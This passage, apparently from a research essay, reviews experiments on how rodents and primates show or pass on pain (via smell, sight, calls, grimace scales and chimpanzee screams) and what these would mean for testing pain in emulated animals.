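One likely reason is that so many of the studies were about fear. In the 2021 experiments, fear and pain affected the bystander's behaviour through different brain pathways, so familiarity could matter for one and not the other. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors* (Du, Yu and Wang, 2024) combined experiments on how rodents behave towards others after catching another animal's fear or pain. Contagious fear seemed to make them avoid other animals, while contagious pain had the opposite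 effect. The average for emotional contagion is therefore not a reliable estimate of how strongly pain transfers.

### Is the bystander stressed?

Stress can increase sensitivity to pain, and an injured mouse might stress a bystander in the same way as a loud noise would. If that stress explains the bystander's lower pain threshold, then the lower threshold is a fairly unspecific sign that something unpleasant has happened.

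Langford and colleagues thought stress was unlikely to explain the effect, because pairs of strangers showed more signs of stress than cage mates but influenced each other's pain less. Zhang and colleagues' findings support that view. Early separation and silencing neurons towards the back of the paraventricular thalamus each weakened the transfer of pain without changing the mice's anxiety. But a test of general anxiety doesn't measure how stressed a bystander was beside its injured cage mate.

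Stress hormones may prevent strangers from picking up each other's pain. In 2015, Martin and colleagues gave pairs of unfamiliar mice metyrapone, which stops the body making glucocorticoids, the main stress hormones. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* reports that the strangers then writhed more when together after an injection of acetic acid, as cage mates do. Blocking the receptors for these hormones had the same effect. Martin's team also tested people, who held a hand in painfully cold water for 30 seconds, alone and then with someone else. Friends rated the pain higher when they were together. Strangers did too, but only if they had taken metyrapone or first shared an enjoyable activity.

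*Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion* locates at least part of this effect in the prelimbic cortex. The path that Zhang and colleagues studied ends in the same region, so stress among strangers and early separation from the mother may both weaken the transfer by acting there. Nobody has tested this directly.

Stress remains a possible explanation in some experiments, however. Langford's thesis describes male mice whose pain behaviour changed beside a healthy stranger. It fell if they could touch the stranger freely and rose if a barrier limited contact. A researcher who tested only injured strangers behind a barrier could have mistaken the increase for social transfer, so uninjured partners are an important control. The evidence from mice also doesn't show that a rat can live with a dying companion for two weeks without being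 stressed.

### Does the bystander share the pain?

Researchers describe these results with terms ranging from "empathy" to "hyperalgesia", which imply different things about what the bystander experiences. On the strongest interpretation, the bystander feels something like the demonstrator's pain. A more modest interpretation is that seeing or smelling an injured companion makes the bystander's own pain system more sensitive. The bystander would then be comfortable until something touched it, but would react to the touch more strongly than usual. This added sensitivity could be useful in the wild, because whatever hurt one animal may still be nearby.

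Several results fit the idea that bystanders share an unpleasant state. Bystanders avoided the warm floor, which takes more than a reflex. An unfamiliar mouse also sniffed bystanders and injured mice for longer than it sniffed ordinary mice, so bystanders must have differed from ordinary mice in a way another mouse could detect.

There is also evidence from an earlier experiment on alcohol withdrawal. Smith, Walcott and colleagues (2017), in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Contributes to Alcohol Withdrawal-Induced and Socially Transferred Hyperalgesia*, silenced parts of the brain just before testing the paws. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex returned both the withdrawn mice and their bystanders to normal sensitivity. Silencing the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers where and how strongly something touches the body, did neither. In people, the cingulate cortex is associated more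 with how unpleasant a pain is than with where it is. (The tester did not know which mice in a room had drunk alcohol, but the ordinary control mice lived in a different room, so the comparison between them and the bystanders was probably not blind.)

None of this establishes shared pain. A mouse with a primed pain system would also find a warm floor less comfortable, and it might smell or move differently. The cingulate cortex could regulate sensitivity without producing any feeling in the bystander. Most measurements were of paw withdrawal, and *Pain*, an evolutionary review of pain behaviour, notes that critics regard this as a reflex that shows hypersensitivity but not necessarily pain. Langford and colleagues say their results don't require sympathy or conscious thought about the other mouse, and the 2017 paper expresses doubt that social effects on pain in animals necessarily amount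 to empathy.

Priming seems to be the best supported of these readings, though it doesn't exclude a shared feeling. It explains why watching a cage mate writhe makes a mouse more sensitive to heat. It also explains why activating the midbrain neurons Han studied reduced sensitivity in susceptible bystanders and in mice with inflamed paws, but not in mice without hyperalgesia. These tests don't measure how a bystander feels when nothing is touching it. Researchers could give bystanders a painkiller in one chamber and a harmless injection in another, then see which chamber they preferred. Animals with ongoing pain tend to return to the place where they got relief, but a mouse that was only primed should have less reason to.

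An observer who only wants to learn about the injured animal has less need to know whether the bystander is primed or shares the pain, since in both cases something about the injured animal reached the bystander and changed it. The distinction matters more for the bystander's welfare. If the bystander shares the pain, an experiment of this kind makes two animals suffer.

### An emulated bystander

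None of these researchers discuss emulation, so I am extrapolating from their work on animals. Suppose a laboratory ran two emulated mice in one simulated cage, injured the first, and measured the pain threshold in the second mouse's paws an hour later. The second mouse would have no injury of its own to lower that threshold. If the threshold fell, but didn't fall when the second mouse was caged with an uninjured copy of the first, some difference between the injured mouse and the copy must have affected the second mouse through the simulated surroundings.

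The laboratory would have to choose the bystander carefully, because three in ten mice resist social transfer. An emulation of one of these mice should stay at its normal threshold however much pain the demonstrator was in. Running more copies wouldn't help, because they would all be resistant too. Using three bystanders from different donors would cut the chance that all were resistant to about 3 per cent. Testing each donor with an injured cage mate before scanning it would be better still, and would also identify animals like Zhang's, whose early lives had made them poor at detecting pain in others.

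The cues that pass between the animals could also give a false result. If bystanders respond partly to smell, a programmer might write a rule that releases a particular odour whenever a simulated paw is injured. An accurately emulated bystander could then become sensitive even if the demonstrator's brain model were switched off. Its response would show only that the paw was injured, which the programmer already knew. The bystander's change could be evidence of pain only if the cue depended on activity in the demonstrator's nervous system, so that giving the demonstrator simulated morphine, for example, could weaken the cue.

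The same problem can arise in the bystander. Programmers might know that living mice become more sensitive beside an injured cage mate and adjust the emulated bystander until it did too, or train it on recordings of living bystanders. Its lower threshold would then not be evidence that the emulated demonstrator was in pain, because the programmers had built it in. To avoid this, they would need to finish the bystander's model without using any results from transfer experiments, and leave it unchanged when they put it in the cage with the injured demonstrator.

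## Can a recording, a robot or a scripted animal stand in for a companion?

Animals often still respond when researchers replace a companion with only its smell, image or calls. Mice become more sensitive to touch after an hour with the soiled bedding of mice in pain. Their pupils widen at a silent video of a mouse getting a shock, and rats walk towards a loudspeaker that plays 50-kHz calls. These experiments are the best available guide to scripted companions, because a programmer also has to decide which parts of an animal to include. None of the researchers discuss emulation, so everything below about scripted companions is inference from their results.

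### Bedding from mice in pain

In 2016, Smith and colleagues kept each of their mice in its own cage so the animals couldn't touch one another, but the cages had wire tops and no filters, so smells could spread through the room. Eight mice given a harmless injection became sensitive to touch when housed in the same room as eight mice with inflamed paws, and they were still sensitive two weeks later. Eight mice given the same injection but housed in another room soon returned to normal.

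To test smell alone, the team used bedding from mice in alcohol withdrawal, which are also hypersensitive, and from their bystanders. They put small amounts in empty, open cages in a room with eight untreated mice, which became hypersensitive within 24 hours. Bedding from ordinary mice had no effect on another 16, so the smell of strangers wasn't the cause. The smell of alcohol wasn't the cause either, because mice that could drink it constantly did not become hypersensitive, and neither did their neighbours.

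Some of the bedding came from bystanders, so a bystander may give off the smell too. Hypersensitivity could then pass from one bystander to the next, and an observer might struggle to tell which animal started it.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *CFA‐treated mice induce hyperalgesia in healthy mice via an olfactory mechanism*, exposed healthy mice to bedding from mice with inflamed paws. An hour with the bedding made the healthy mice sensitive to touch for three hours, as did an hour with the injured mice themselves. When the researchers destroyed the main smell-detecting lining of the healthy mice's noses, neither the bedding nor the injured mice had this effect. Smell seems to be both sufficient and necessary for a healthy mouse to pick up this sensitivity from an inflamed one.

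This looks inconsistent with the experiments of Langford and colleagues, in which an opaque barrier abolished the extra writhing of paired mice but damage to the nose did not. However, Langford's team measured writhing in injured mice, while the 2023 team tested the paws of uninjured bystanders afterwards. A mouse sees a companion writhe immediately, whereas a smell builds up and lingers, so sight may affect the timing of pain behaviour and smell lasting sensitivity.

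A partition test from 2017 fits this explanation less well. In *Low empathy-like behaviour in male mice associates with impaired sociability*, 28 mice with a weak formalin injection each sat beside a cage mate with a stronger one. Fourteen could see the cage mate through a transparent, perforated partition and licked their paws for an average of 55 seconds. The other 14 sat behind an opaque wall and licked for an average of 59 seconds. The paper concludes that smell is enough, but an opaque wall doesn't stop sound, and there was no group without a cage mate. Licking times also varied so much that seeing the cage mate could have added as much as 20 seconds.

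### What the smell reveals

Bystanders may be smelling illness rather than pain. The 2023 team analysed the bedding and found that inflamed mice released more compounds associated with disease. In the 2021 experiment, giving morphine to a mouse's partner reduced the mouse's own sensitivity, which is evidence against this explanation, but those mice could also see, hear and touch each other. Testing bystanders with bedding from inflamed mice given morphine would help to separate pain from illness.

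The smell of a healthy mouse can also change another mouse's sensitivity to pain. Rosen, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Olfactory exposure to late-pregnant and lactating mice causes stress-induced analgesia*, found that being near pregnant or nursing females made male mice less sensitive to pain. The smell stressed the males, and stress can dull pain. Researchers should therefore expose an emulated bystander to several control smells before interpreting its response to the smell of injury.

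Stress doesn't seem to explain the 2016 results. Smith and colleagues found that the bystanders in their alcohol experiments behaved normally in a maze test for anxiety and had normal levels of stress hormone. Neither an anti-anxiety drug nor one that blocks the hormone's production restored their normal sensitivity. The researchers acknowledge that stress might still have started the change and then subsided. Mice do find the smell unpleasant. Ryabinin reports in *Social transfer of hyperalgesia in rodents* that they avoid it when given a choice. Ryabinin also reports that hyperalgesia spreads between prairie voles.

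A bystander can stay sensitive after the demonstrator has recovered. When Smith and colleagues gave alcohol back to the withdrawn mice, the mice's sensitivity returned to normal within four hours, but their bystanders' did not. A bystander's sensitivity may therefore reflect the demonstrator's state some hours earlier. In an emulation, a scripted smell would need to last for a realistic time and then fade, or the bystander might stay sensitive for longer than a living animal would.

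In the 2016 study, strangers developed the hypersensitivity as readily as familiar mice. This would make a script easier to write, because the smell needn't come from a cage mate. But the "familiar" mice had only arrived in the same shipment, while the mice in Langford's study had shared a cage for weeks, so the 2016 comparison is a much weaker test of familiarity.

### A mouse on a screen

Caldarelli, Zucca and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks*, tested what sight contributes. They held two cage mates' heads still on separate treadmills, 13 centimetres apart, gave one mouse one-second shocks to the tail, and measured the other's pupils, which widen with arousal. The pupils of 32 observers widened when the other mouse got a shock, and widened more when the shock was stronger. The observers' running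 did not change, so recording only their movement would have missed the response.

The researchers then put an opaque screen between the mice. The pupils of 30 observers still widened, presumably because the observers could hear or smell the other mouse, but less than without the screen. Finally, 18 mice watched a video of a mouse getting a shock, with no live mouse present. Their pupils widened too, though less than when mice watched a live one.

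Mice also saw two altered versions of the video, one upside down and one with each frame scrambled so that the brightness, contrast and motion stayed the same but the mouse was no longer recognisable. The upright video had the largest effect, followed by the inverted one and then the scrambled one. Mice therefore respond to more than flicker or movement, and a scripted companion should probably look like a mouse the right way up.

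The observers' own history may explain part of the effect. All of them had earlier received tail shocks in the same apparatus where they watched the videos, and they wore a dummy electrode on the tail while watching. The sight of a startled mouse may have made them expect another shock. An emulation of a donor that had never been shocked might respond less. The screen test always came after an hour of live shocks, so tiredness or loss of interest could explain some of the drop.

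It is also hard to tell whether a mouse is responding to another mouse's distress or to its sudden movement. Caldarelli and colleagues compared the shock strength at which each observer responded with the strengths at which its partner's pupils and running had changed. The observers' thresholds were correlated with their partners' pupil thresholds (0.39) but not significantly with their running thresholds (0.13). The researchers take this as evidence that observers detect distress. With only 32 pairs, though, the two correlations are too close to show that observers respond to distress rather than movement.

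Whatever the observers detected aroused them. But pupils can widen with fear or interest as well as pain, and nobody tested the observers' paws, so the experiment doesn't show that a video can transfer pain.

The team also looked for recent activity in 169 brain regions after live encounters. Compared with mice that neither received nor watched shocks, observers had more active cells in 88 regions, including all 44 that were more active in the shocked mice. Each group had only six or seven animals and the researchers didn't correct for making so many comparisons, but chance should have produced only about eight such regions. They did not repeat this after a video, which could widen a mouse's pupils without engaging the same network. In an emulation, a laboratory could check this by comparing the activity of every modelled neuron during live and video encounters.

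### How much pain the partner shows

A programmer also has to decide how a scripted demonstrator should behave. Li, Yu and colleagues (2018, *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain*) gave male rats injuries that cause more or less visible pain, then put each one with an uninjured cage mate for 30 minutes.

Rats injected with bee venom or formalin flinch, lick the injected paw and keep their weight off it. Their cage mates became more sensitive to touch in both hind paws for four to five hours. Rats that have just received complete Freund's adjuvant walk almost normally, although the paw swells, and their cage mates did not become more sensitive. The cage mates of rats that had received bee venom two hours earlier and had stopped flinching did not become more sensitive either. When the researchers numbed the injected paw with lidocaine, the injected rats showed much less pain and their cage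 mates' sensitivity increased less.

Li and colleagues conclude that a short meeting transfers pain only if the partner visibly expresses it. That is plausible, but rats that show less pain may also be in less pain, especially if their paws are numb or the adjuvant has only just been injected. The cage mates also spent more time grooming and licking rats injected with bee venom than those injected with adjuvant, so they had more chance to smell, taste and touch the bee venom rats. The experiment didn't block any of the senses, so it can't show that sight was responsible.

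An animal that spends enough time with a companion in pain can be affected even when the pain is barely visible. Rats became more sensitive after living for two weeks with a cage mate that had an inflamed paw or a damaged leg nerve, though these injuries cause little flinching or licking. In mice, an hour with an inflamed cage mate is enough. Perhaps a smell accumulates, or the uninjured animal eventually notices small signs that a person would miss.

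For a short run, then, a scripted rat should flinch and lick its paw. The programmer could take these movements from recordings, or use a virtual rat like the one Aldarondo and colleagues trained. We don't know whether the movements would be enough without a smell and a body to touch, because Li's rats had all three.

### Calls from a loudspeaker

Sound is the easiest part of a companion to replace, because researchers can record a call, play it back and alter it. When Fendt and colleagues exposed rats to predator odours, a few rats made 22-kHz calls. The team played some of these calls, and calls from a rat expecting a foot shock, to 20 male rats that had never been in an experiment. Each recording lasted a minute, and each rat was alone on a raised maze with eight arms when it listened.

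At low volume (40 to 50 decibels), the rats moved about less during the calls. They did not do this during a control sound with the same timing and loudness, which the researchers made by scrambling the calls and raising their pitch by 25 kHz. At 70 to 80 decibels, the rats' responses to the real calls and the control sound differed less clearly. Any loud noise might make a rat cautious, but the loud session always came two to three weeks after the quiet one, so the rats' earlier experience could also have changed their response.

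The 50-kHz calls have the opposite effect. In 2007, Wöhr and Schwarting used a similar maze and played calls recorded from a rat exploring a cage that carried its cage mate's scent. The 12 juvenile listeners moved more during these calls and spent more time in the arms nearest the loudspeaker. They moved less during 22-kHz calls than during 50-kHz calls, but not measurably less than during background noise.

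Wöhr and Schwarting also replaced each 50-kHz call with a plain tone of the same length and main pitch. Rats approached these tones too, and adults in particular hardly distinguished them from real calls. A programmer who only wanted a rat to approach could leave out much of the call's detail. But approach would be weak evidence that an emulated rat had taken the sound for another rat.

*Studying Rat Social Behavior in a Seminatural Environment* (Sousa, 2026) describes groups of juvenile rats that lived in a burrow system for five days while a loudspeaker occasionally played calls. The 50-kHz calls made the rats more active, usually in the direction of the sound, but did not clearly make them play. The 22-kHz calls did not make them more active. This is only a conference abstract, but it suggests that calls from a loudspeaker still affect rats that have real companions, and that a call can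 bring a rat closer without producing the social behaviour that normally follows.

### Companions that react

The bedding, videos and loudspeakers were all open-loop companions, which do the same thing whatever the subject does. A closed-loop companion reacts. In symbols, where *t* is the time since the start of the run:

open loop: companion's action at time *t* = *r*(*t*)

closed loop: companion's action at time *t* = *f*(everything the subject has done up to *t*)

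Here *r* is a recording or a fixed list of actions, and *f* is a rule for responding, which could be as simple as turning to face the subject whenever it calls.

Some responses to another animal's pain don't require a companion that reacts to the observer, since bedding can trigger them. The live mouse in the pupil experiment also had little chance to react to its observer, because its head was fixed and its shocks came on a schedule. The larger response to a live mouse than to a video is therefore more likely to depend on sound, smell or depth than on interaction.

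Calling may depend more on a companion that can respond. Adult rats in Wöhr and Schwarting's experiment made a few 50-kHz calls in response to the recordings. A living rat might have answered and kept the exchange going, but the loudspeaker couldn't. Seagraves and colleagues' male mice called more beside an awake male but not beside an anaesthetised one, although the awake male's movement alone might explain the difference.

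Robots are the usual way to give a living animal a partner that reacts. *Interactive neurorobotics* reports that rats approach, avoid, sniff and follow moving robots much as they do other rats, and position themselves similarly around both. Movement that the robot starts by itself seems especially important. But a rat may also sniff or avoid an unfamiliar object, and the paper leaves open whether these encounters are social.

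A robot's movement matters as well as its appearance. *Learning Rat-Like Behavioral Interaction Using a Small-Scale Robotic Rat* describes an experiment by Kopman and co-workers with a robotic fish that resembled a zebrafish in shape and colour. Real zebrafish responded differently when the robot's tail-beating pattern changed. The same paper describes robots that learn from their encounters and adapt to the animal they meet, which makes them closed-loop companions.

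*Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* reports that living rats rescued a "trapped" robotic rat in a study by Quinn and co-workers. The robot can't have been distressed, so a rat's attempt to free a companion doesn't show that the companion is suffering. The paper cautions that nobody has established how far an inanimate object can produce social behaviour in rats, and recommends tests that vary appearance, sound, scent and posture separately. It describes smell as particularly difficult, because researchers had given their robots only neutral scents to tell them apart.

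Such tests should be easier with an emulated rat, since a programmer can remove the companion's smell or freeze its posture without building another robot. A laboratory could also test directly whether it matters that a companion reacts, by letting an emulated rat interact with a responsive companion, recording everything the companion does, and replaying the recording to the same rat. The second run would have to start from a slightly different state or use different random activity in the rat's neurons. Otherwise the rat would behave exactly as it had before, and the recording would seem to react to it just as the live companion had.

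### Does the response fade?

An animal might stop responding to a companion that keeps repeating itself. In the pupil experiment, observers saw a live mouse get the strongest shock 12 times in an hour, and their response did not change significantly between the first time and the last. This suggests that repeated signs of distress can keep their effect, but the comparison didn't include the videos. Each mouse watched each version of the shock video 18 times, and it may have lost interest in a recording sooner than it would in a cage mate.

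In rats, repeated exposure strengthened the transfer of pain. Li and colleagues put ten observers with three injured cage mates in turn, for half an hour each, and these observers became more sensitive to pain than those that had met only one. They had also spent three times as long with animals in pain, and with a different rat each time, so this doesn't show that the same half-hour recording would work as well the third time.

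A laboratory can avoid the problem by restarting the emulated animal from the same saved state before each test, so every showing is its first. This doesn't work for changes that take days or weeks, such as those in Li's rats that lived with an injured cage mate. A script that runs that long needs varied behaviour, and the companion should probably also eat, sleep and react when the subject touches it.

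### What a script has to supply

The table lists the least that a scripted companion would probably need in order to produce each response in an accurately emulated animal.

| Response in the emulated animal | What the script has to supply | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse becomes more sensitive to touch | Smell of an inflamed mouse for about an hour | Which compounds matter |
| Rat becomes more sensitive to touch | A cage mate that flinches and licks its paw for half an hour, probably with smell and touch | Whether visible pain is enough |
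| Injured mouse writhes more | Sight of a writhing cage mate | How the mouse recognises its cage mate |
| Mouse's pupils widen | Upright moving image of a mouse getting a shock | Whether the donor must have had shocks |
| Rat moves about less | Quiet 22-kHz calls | Whether volume or experience changes the effect |
| Rat approaches | 50-kHz calls, or tones with the same timing | Whether the rat takes the sound for another rat |
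| Injured or frightened animal calls more | Probably an awake companion that moves | None of the substitutes above tested this |

Smell is the hardest of these to supply, because nobody can record a smell and play it back like a call. But an emulated environment only has to make the right neurons in the emulated nose fire, which it can do without the molecules. Researchers could record the activity of a donor's smell neurons while it sniffed an injured cage mate's bedding, then reproduce that activity in the emulation without knowing which compound caused it.

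Even an open-loop companion needs an environment that responds to the subject. If the emulated mouse walks away, the other mouse should look smaller, sound quieter and smell weaker. Otherwise, the emulated mouse might react to the strangeness of the scene. The environment also has to reproduce ultrasound without distorting its pitch.

### Responding to a script and serving as a bystander

If an injured emulated rat called more when a scripted rat was in the cage, it would show an audience effect, even though the scripted rat had no brain. The scripted rat should stay silent at first, because its 22-kHz calls might frighten the injured rat into calling.

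A scripted demonstrator can likewise show whether an emulated mouse can catch another's pain. It would be sensible to run this test before injuring a second emulated animal. If the mouse didn't respond to a convincing script, the laboratory would have reason to check the mouse's nose and eyes and the donor's history first.

The same test is a useful control for later experiments. If the mouse became just as sensitive beside a scripted demonstrator as beside an injured emulated one, its sensitivity would show that it had detected the usual signs of pain, but not whether pain had caused those signs.

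A scripted animal still can't serve as the bystander, because its program determines its sensitivity, and machine learning doesn't really solve this. Programmers could train a scripted bystander on recordings of living mice to predict how sensitive a real mouse would become beside a particular demonstrator. This would score the demonstrator's smells, sounds and movements automatically, and possibly well. But an observer could get the same information by analysing those signs directly, and the prediction might fail if the emulated demonstrator behaved unlike any mouse in the recordings.

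An emulated bystander can also respond only to those signs. Its advantage is that its nervous system is copied from a living mouse and may respond to signs that no programmer has thought to measure. This is most useful for movements and calls, which the demonstrator's emulated brain produces, and less useful for smell if a programmer has decided which odors an injured body gives off.

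## What do primates' calls and self-directed behaviours show about pain?

A monkey in pain tends to move less, hunch and narrow its eyes, and researchers have tested these signs in monkeys that had surgery, with moderate success. Calls and self-directed behaviours are less useful as signs of pain. A chimpanzee's scream changes depending on who is nearby, monkeys scratch when they are tense, and a rhesus monkey that bites itself may be reacting to years of living alone.

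None of these researchers discuss emulation, so everything below about emulated primates is extrapolation from living ones.

### What veterinarians look for

Paterson and Turner (2022), in *Challenges with Assessing and Treating Pain in Research Primates*, surveyed 93 veterinarians, most of whom looked after macaques in American laboratories. All 86 who answered the question about signs of pain looked at general activity, and 84 looked at how much the animal ate. More than nine in ten also looked at posture, lameness, and whether the animal was guarding a body part or had stopped using it. Most worked at institutions with no formal policy for assessing pain.

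None of these signs is specific to pain. A monkey may eat less because it is ill, or because painkillers or anaesthetics have reduced its appetite. It may sit hunched because it is depressed. Pain raises heart rate and stress hormones, but so does catching a monkey to measure them. Paterson and Turner advise comparing each animal with its own normal behaviour.

Some signs also require company. Paterson and Turner describe a worksheet for judging a primate's quality of life that includes grooming companions, huddling, play-wrestling, fighting and submissive gestures. A monkey emulated alone could do none of these things, however well it felt, so a veterinarian could not use that part of the usual checklist.

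### Macaques before and after surgery

Descovich, Richmond and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunities for Refinement in Neuroscience*, filmed 36 rhesus macaques that were due to have operations for brain research anyway. Twenty-seven of the operations were moderately severe. They included skull implants, wires in the muscles and surgery for optogenetics, in which researchers use light to control neurons. The other nine were milder and only cleaned or repaired an existing skull implant. The researchers analysed 20 minutes of film from each of four times:

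- before the operation
- later the same day, once the monkey could move about normally
- the next morning, just before its next dose of painkiller
- 30 or 60 minutes after that dose

A good sign of pain should be most common just before the painkiller is given and less common afterwards. The table gives the estimated chance of seeing each behaviour at least once in 20 minutes.

| Behaviour | Before surgery | Same day | Next morning, before painkiller | After painkiller |
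|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightens lips | 34% | 43% | 80% | 69% |
| Chews without food | 63% | 76% | 93% | 75% |
| Runs | 47% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| Touches a wound | 36% | 68% | 89% | 83% |
| Climbs or hangs | 89% | 17% | 28% | 53% |

Descovich and colleagues consider the first three behaviours the best candidates for signs of pain. All three changed in the expected direction, but the changes after the painkiller were small enough to be due to chance. Signs of pain should also vary with the severity of the operation, and these behaviours didn't.

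The monkeys touched their wounds about 5 times per 20 minutes before surgery (most had had earlier operations), about 15 times the next morning, and still about 13 times after the painkiller. A healing wound can itch or feel strange, so a monkey may touch one that doesn't hurt.

The team also tested whether they could identify the period a recording came from by using all the behaviours together. They trained a statistical model on 18 monkeys and tested it on nine others. On average, the model correctly classified 48 per cent of the recordings made before surgery but only 26 per cent of those made just before the painkiller, when pain should have been worst. Guessing among the four periods would get 25 per cent right.

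Descovich and colleagues also counted calls and scratches, and they don't list either among the behaviours that changed after surgery. Each monkey was alone in its cage but could hear other macaques and see some of them, so lack of an audience can't explain the lack of change in calling.

The later *Development and validation of a cynomolgus macaque grimace scale* (Paterson, O’Malley and colleagues, 2023) had clearer results. The researchers filmed 43 young macaques before and after surgeons implanted a transmitter to record brain and muscle activity. The monkeys stayed in their home cages, almost all with cage mates, and no people were in the room. Twelve trained scorers, who did not know when each image was taken, rated 1,940 still images for narrowed eyes, lowered brows, tightened lips and hunched posture.

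The scores were higher than normal 3, 4, 5 and 17 hours after surgery, but not after 24 or 36 hours. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scorers reached at least 0.92 for hunched posture, about 0.8 for narrowed eyes, and between 0.09 and 0.46 for tightened lips. Lip tightening was one of Descovich's candidate signs of pain, and her team had coded faces from video at a fifth to a tenth of normal speed. Lip tightening may be a real sign that people can't see reliably in a still image.

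It is less certain that the scale measures pain. The grimace scores rose along with behaviour that Paterson's team associated with pain, but the correlation was only 0.35, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation. Some of the correlation is circular, because hunching counted towards both measures. The study also had no group of macaques given the anaesthetic without the surgery. The team left out the first two hours to avoid drowsy animals, but some after-effects of the anaesthetic could have lasted longer.

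Drowsiness is a particular problem for signs that involve the eyes. Descovich's monkeys half-closed their eyes most on the day of surgery, when the anaesthetic was still wearing off. *Investigating subtle changes in facial expression to assess acute pain* describes Japanese macaques the day after abdominal surgery. Some had one eye more closed than the other, or both eyes half open, but these changes came and went, so a single photograph could easily miss them.

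Researchers have tested few other primates. Descovich and colleagues cite a study in which female baboons, all given painkillers, stood less and were less alert after abdominal surgery but walked and foraged as usual. Paterson and Turner report that after surgery some baboons given one painkiller were less active and had faster heart rates than baboons given two, which suggests that one wasn't enough. *Review of Environmental and Health Factors Impacting Captive Common Marmoset Welfare* calls for a marmoset score like Paterson's.

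Software may eventually replace the human scorers. *Behavioral characterization of dynamic facial expression perception in rhesus monkeys* (2026) describes a program that tracks points on a monkey's face and identifies which muscles are moving. *Quantifying Facial Gestures Using Deep Learning in a New World Monkey* describes a similar program, which more than 80 per cent of the time recognised the face that a cotton-top tamarin makes while calling. Neither study tested its program on pain. With an emulated monkey, a laboratory could read the brain's commands to the facial muscles without a camera, just as it could read the commands that produce calls.

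The grimace study also found that the macaques spent more time huddling with and embracing their cage mates for up to a day after surgery. An emulated macaque run alone might want to do the same, but it couldn't without a companion.

### Do monkeys hide their pain?

Veterinarians often say that monkeys hide pain from people. *The Promise of Behavioral Tracking Systems for Advancing Primate Animal Welfare* calls macaques "notorious for masking clinical signs of illness and injury" and suggests that they may be concealing weakness from members of their own group or from predators.

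The best evidence comes from comparing video with direct observation. Paterson and Turner cite a report that rhesus macaques suppressed signs of illness when a person watched them directly, compared with when a camera recorded them. The report was about illness in general, and a sick monkey need not be in pain. But if the same is true of pain, veterinarians are probably missing some of it, since 91 per cent of the survey's respondents assessed pain by direct observation and only 34 per cent by indirect means such as video.

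The two surgery studies fit the idea loosely. Staff came in and out of view while Descovich's team was filming, and the team suggests that the monkeys may have masked their pain because staff and other macaques were nearby. Paterson's macaques had no people in the room and showed clearer signs of pain. However, this difference could have arisen solely because Paterson's macaques all had the same operation at about the same age, while Descovich's had several kinds of operation and were between 4 and 13 years old.

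Paterson's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that macaques hide pain from one another. Nearly all of her monkeys had cage mates a short distance away, and their grimace scores still rose. They might have grimaced even more alone, but company evidently didn't suppress the grimacing completely.

A sore monkey that sits up and looks alert when somebody walks in may be watching a possible threat rather than hiding its pain. *Behavioural Profiles in Captive-Bred Cynomolgus Macaques* notes that caged monkeys commonly threaten a person who stares at them. The monkey may also be in less pain for the moment, since stress can dull pain, as it did in Rosen's male mice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to film the same monkeys with and without a person in the room, both before and after a painkiller. None of the studies above did this.

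Company might instead make signs of pain stronger, because showing pain could bring help from companions. Descovich and colleagues mention this possibility but say there is little evidence for it. According to the project page for their research at the NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to reduce and replace animal experiments, facial expressions are social signals, and the presence of other monkeys or staff is expected to change both how often a monkey makes an expression and what it looks like.

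A laboratory could watch an emulated macaque without simulating a human observer, so the monkey would have nobody to hide its pain from. Remote video is the closest equivalent with living monkeys, so Paterson's study is a better guide to emulated macaques than one with an observer beside the cage. But if macaques always conceal weakness in case a predator is near, removing the observer won't make their pain easier to see.

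### Screams and who is near

In *Chimpanzees modify recruitment screams as a function of audience composition*, Slocombe and Zuberbühler (2007) recorded wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest screaming because another chimpanzee had attacked or threatened them. They analysed 84 bouts of screaming from 21 victims. Two of each victim's bouts came from severe attacks, in which the aggressor hit or chased the victim, and two came from mild ones, in which the aggressor charged past or adopted a threatening posture.

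Victims of severe attacks gave longer, higher-pitched screams, in longer and slower bouts, than victims of mild attacks. A statistical model using nine acoustic measurements correctly sorted 81 per cent of the bouts by whether the attack was severe or mild.

The screams also depended on the audience, but only in severe attacks. They lasted 0.58 seconds on average if a chimpanzee nearby ranked at least as high as the aggressor, and 0.39 seconds otherwise. The longer screams sounded like a response to an even worse attack, although the attacks were, if anything, less violent. The aggressor made physical contact in 36 per cent of severe attacks with such a bystander, compared with 64 per cent of those without one. Slocombe and Zuberbühler conclude that the victims were exaggerating.

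The victims seem to have been responding to whether a bystander could stand up to that particular aggressor. The number of chimpanzees nearby made no difference. A bystander who outranked the victim was present in 41 of the 42 severe attacks, so victims weren't just responding to the presence of one.

Exaggeration would make sense if it brought help, but victims that changed their screams did not clearly get more help than those that didn't (10 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 11). Bystanders took some action in 16 of the 84 conflicts, such as attacking the aggressor or following or embracing the victim. In 13 of the 16, the bystander ranked at least as high as the aggressor.

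The victims may not have meant to deceive anyone. Slocombe and Zuberbühler acknowledge that seeing a possible ally might change a chimpanzee's confidence or emotional state, which could in turn change its voice. The comparison is also small, with 12 victims with a high-ranking bystander and 9 different victims without one.

The bigger problem for inferring pain is that the study never measured injury. It counted chimpanzees as victims of severe attacks even if they had fled from an aggressor without being touched, so an uninjured animal can give a severe-sounding scream. Fear of being caught would explain the screams at least as well as pain would. Even if pain does lengthen a scream, screams were also about 50% longer when an ally was present, and an observer who didn't know about the ally could mistake the extra length for a sign of more pain.

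A scream may also be meant for the attacker. *Correlates of social role and conflict severity* found that wild vervet monkeys' screams were noisier and harsher in severe fights. The paper suggests that harsh screams could drive off an opponent as well as attract help. In an earlier study it cites, mothers approached and threatened the opponent in 22 per cent of conflicts in which their young screamed.

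If an emulated chimpanzee with a simulated injury were run alone, it would have no attacker to repel and no ally to call, so its silence would be as hard to interpret as a lone rat's. The observations of chimpanzees in Uganda don't show whether a lone chimpanzee would scream, because every victim had at least its aggressor nearby.

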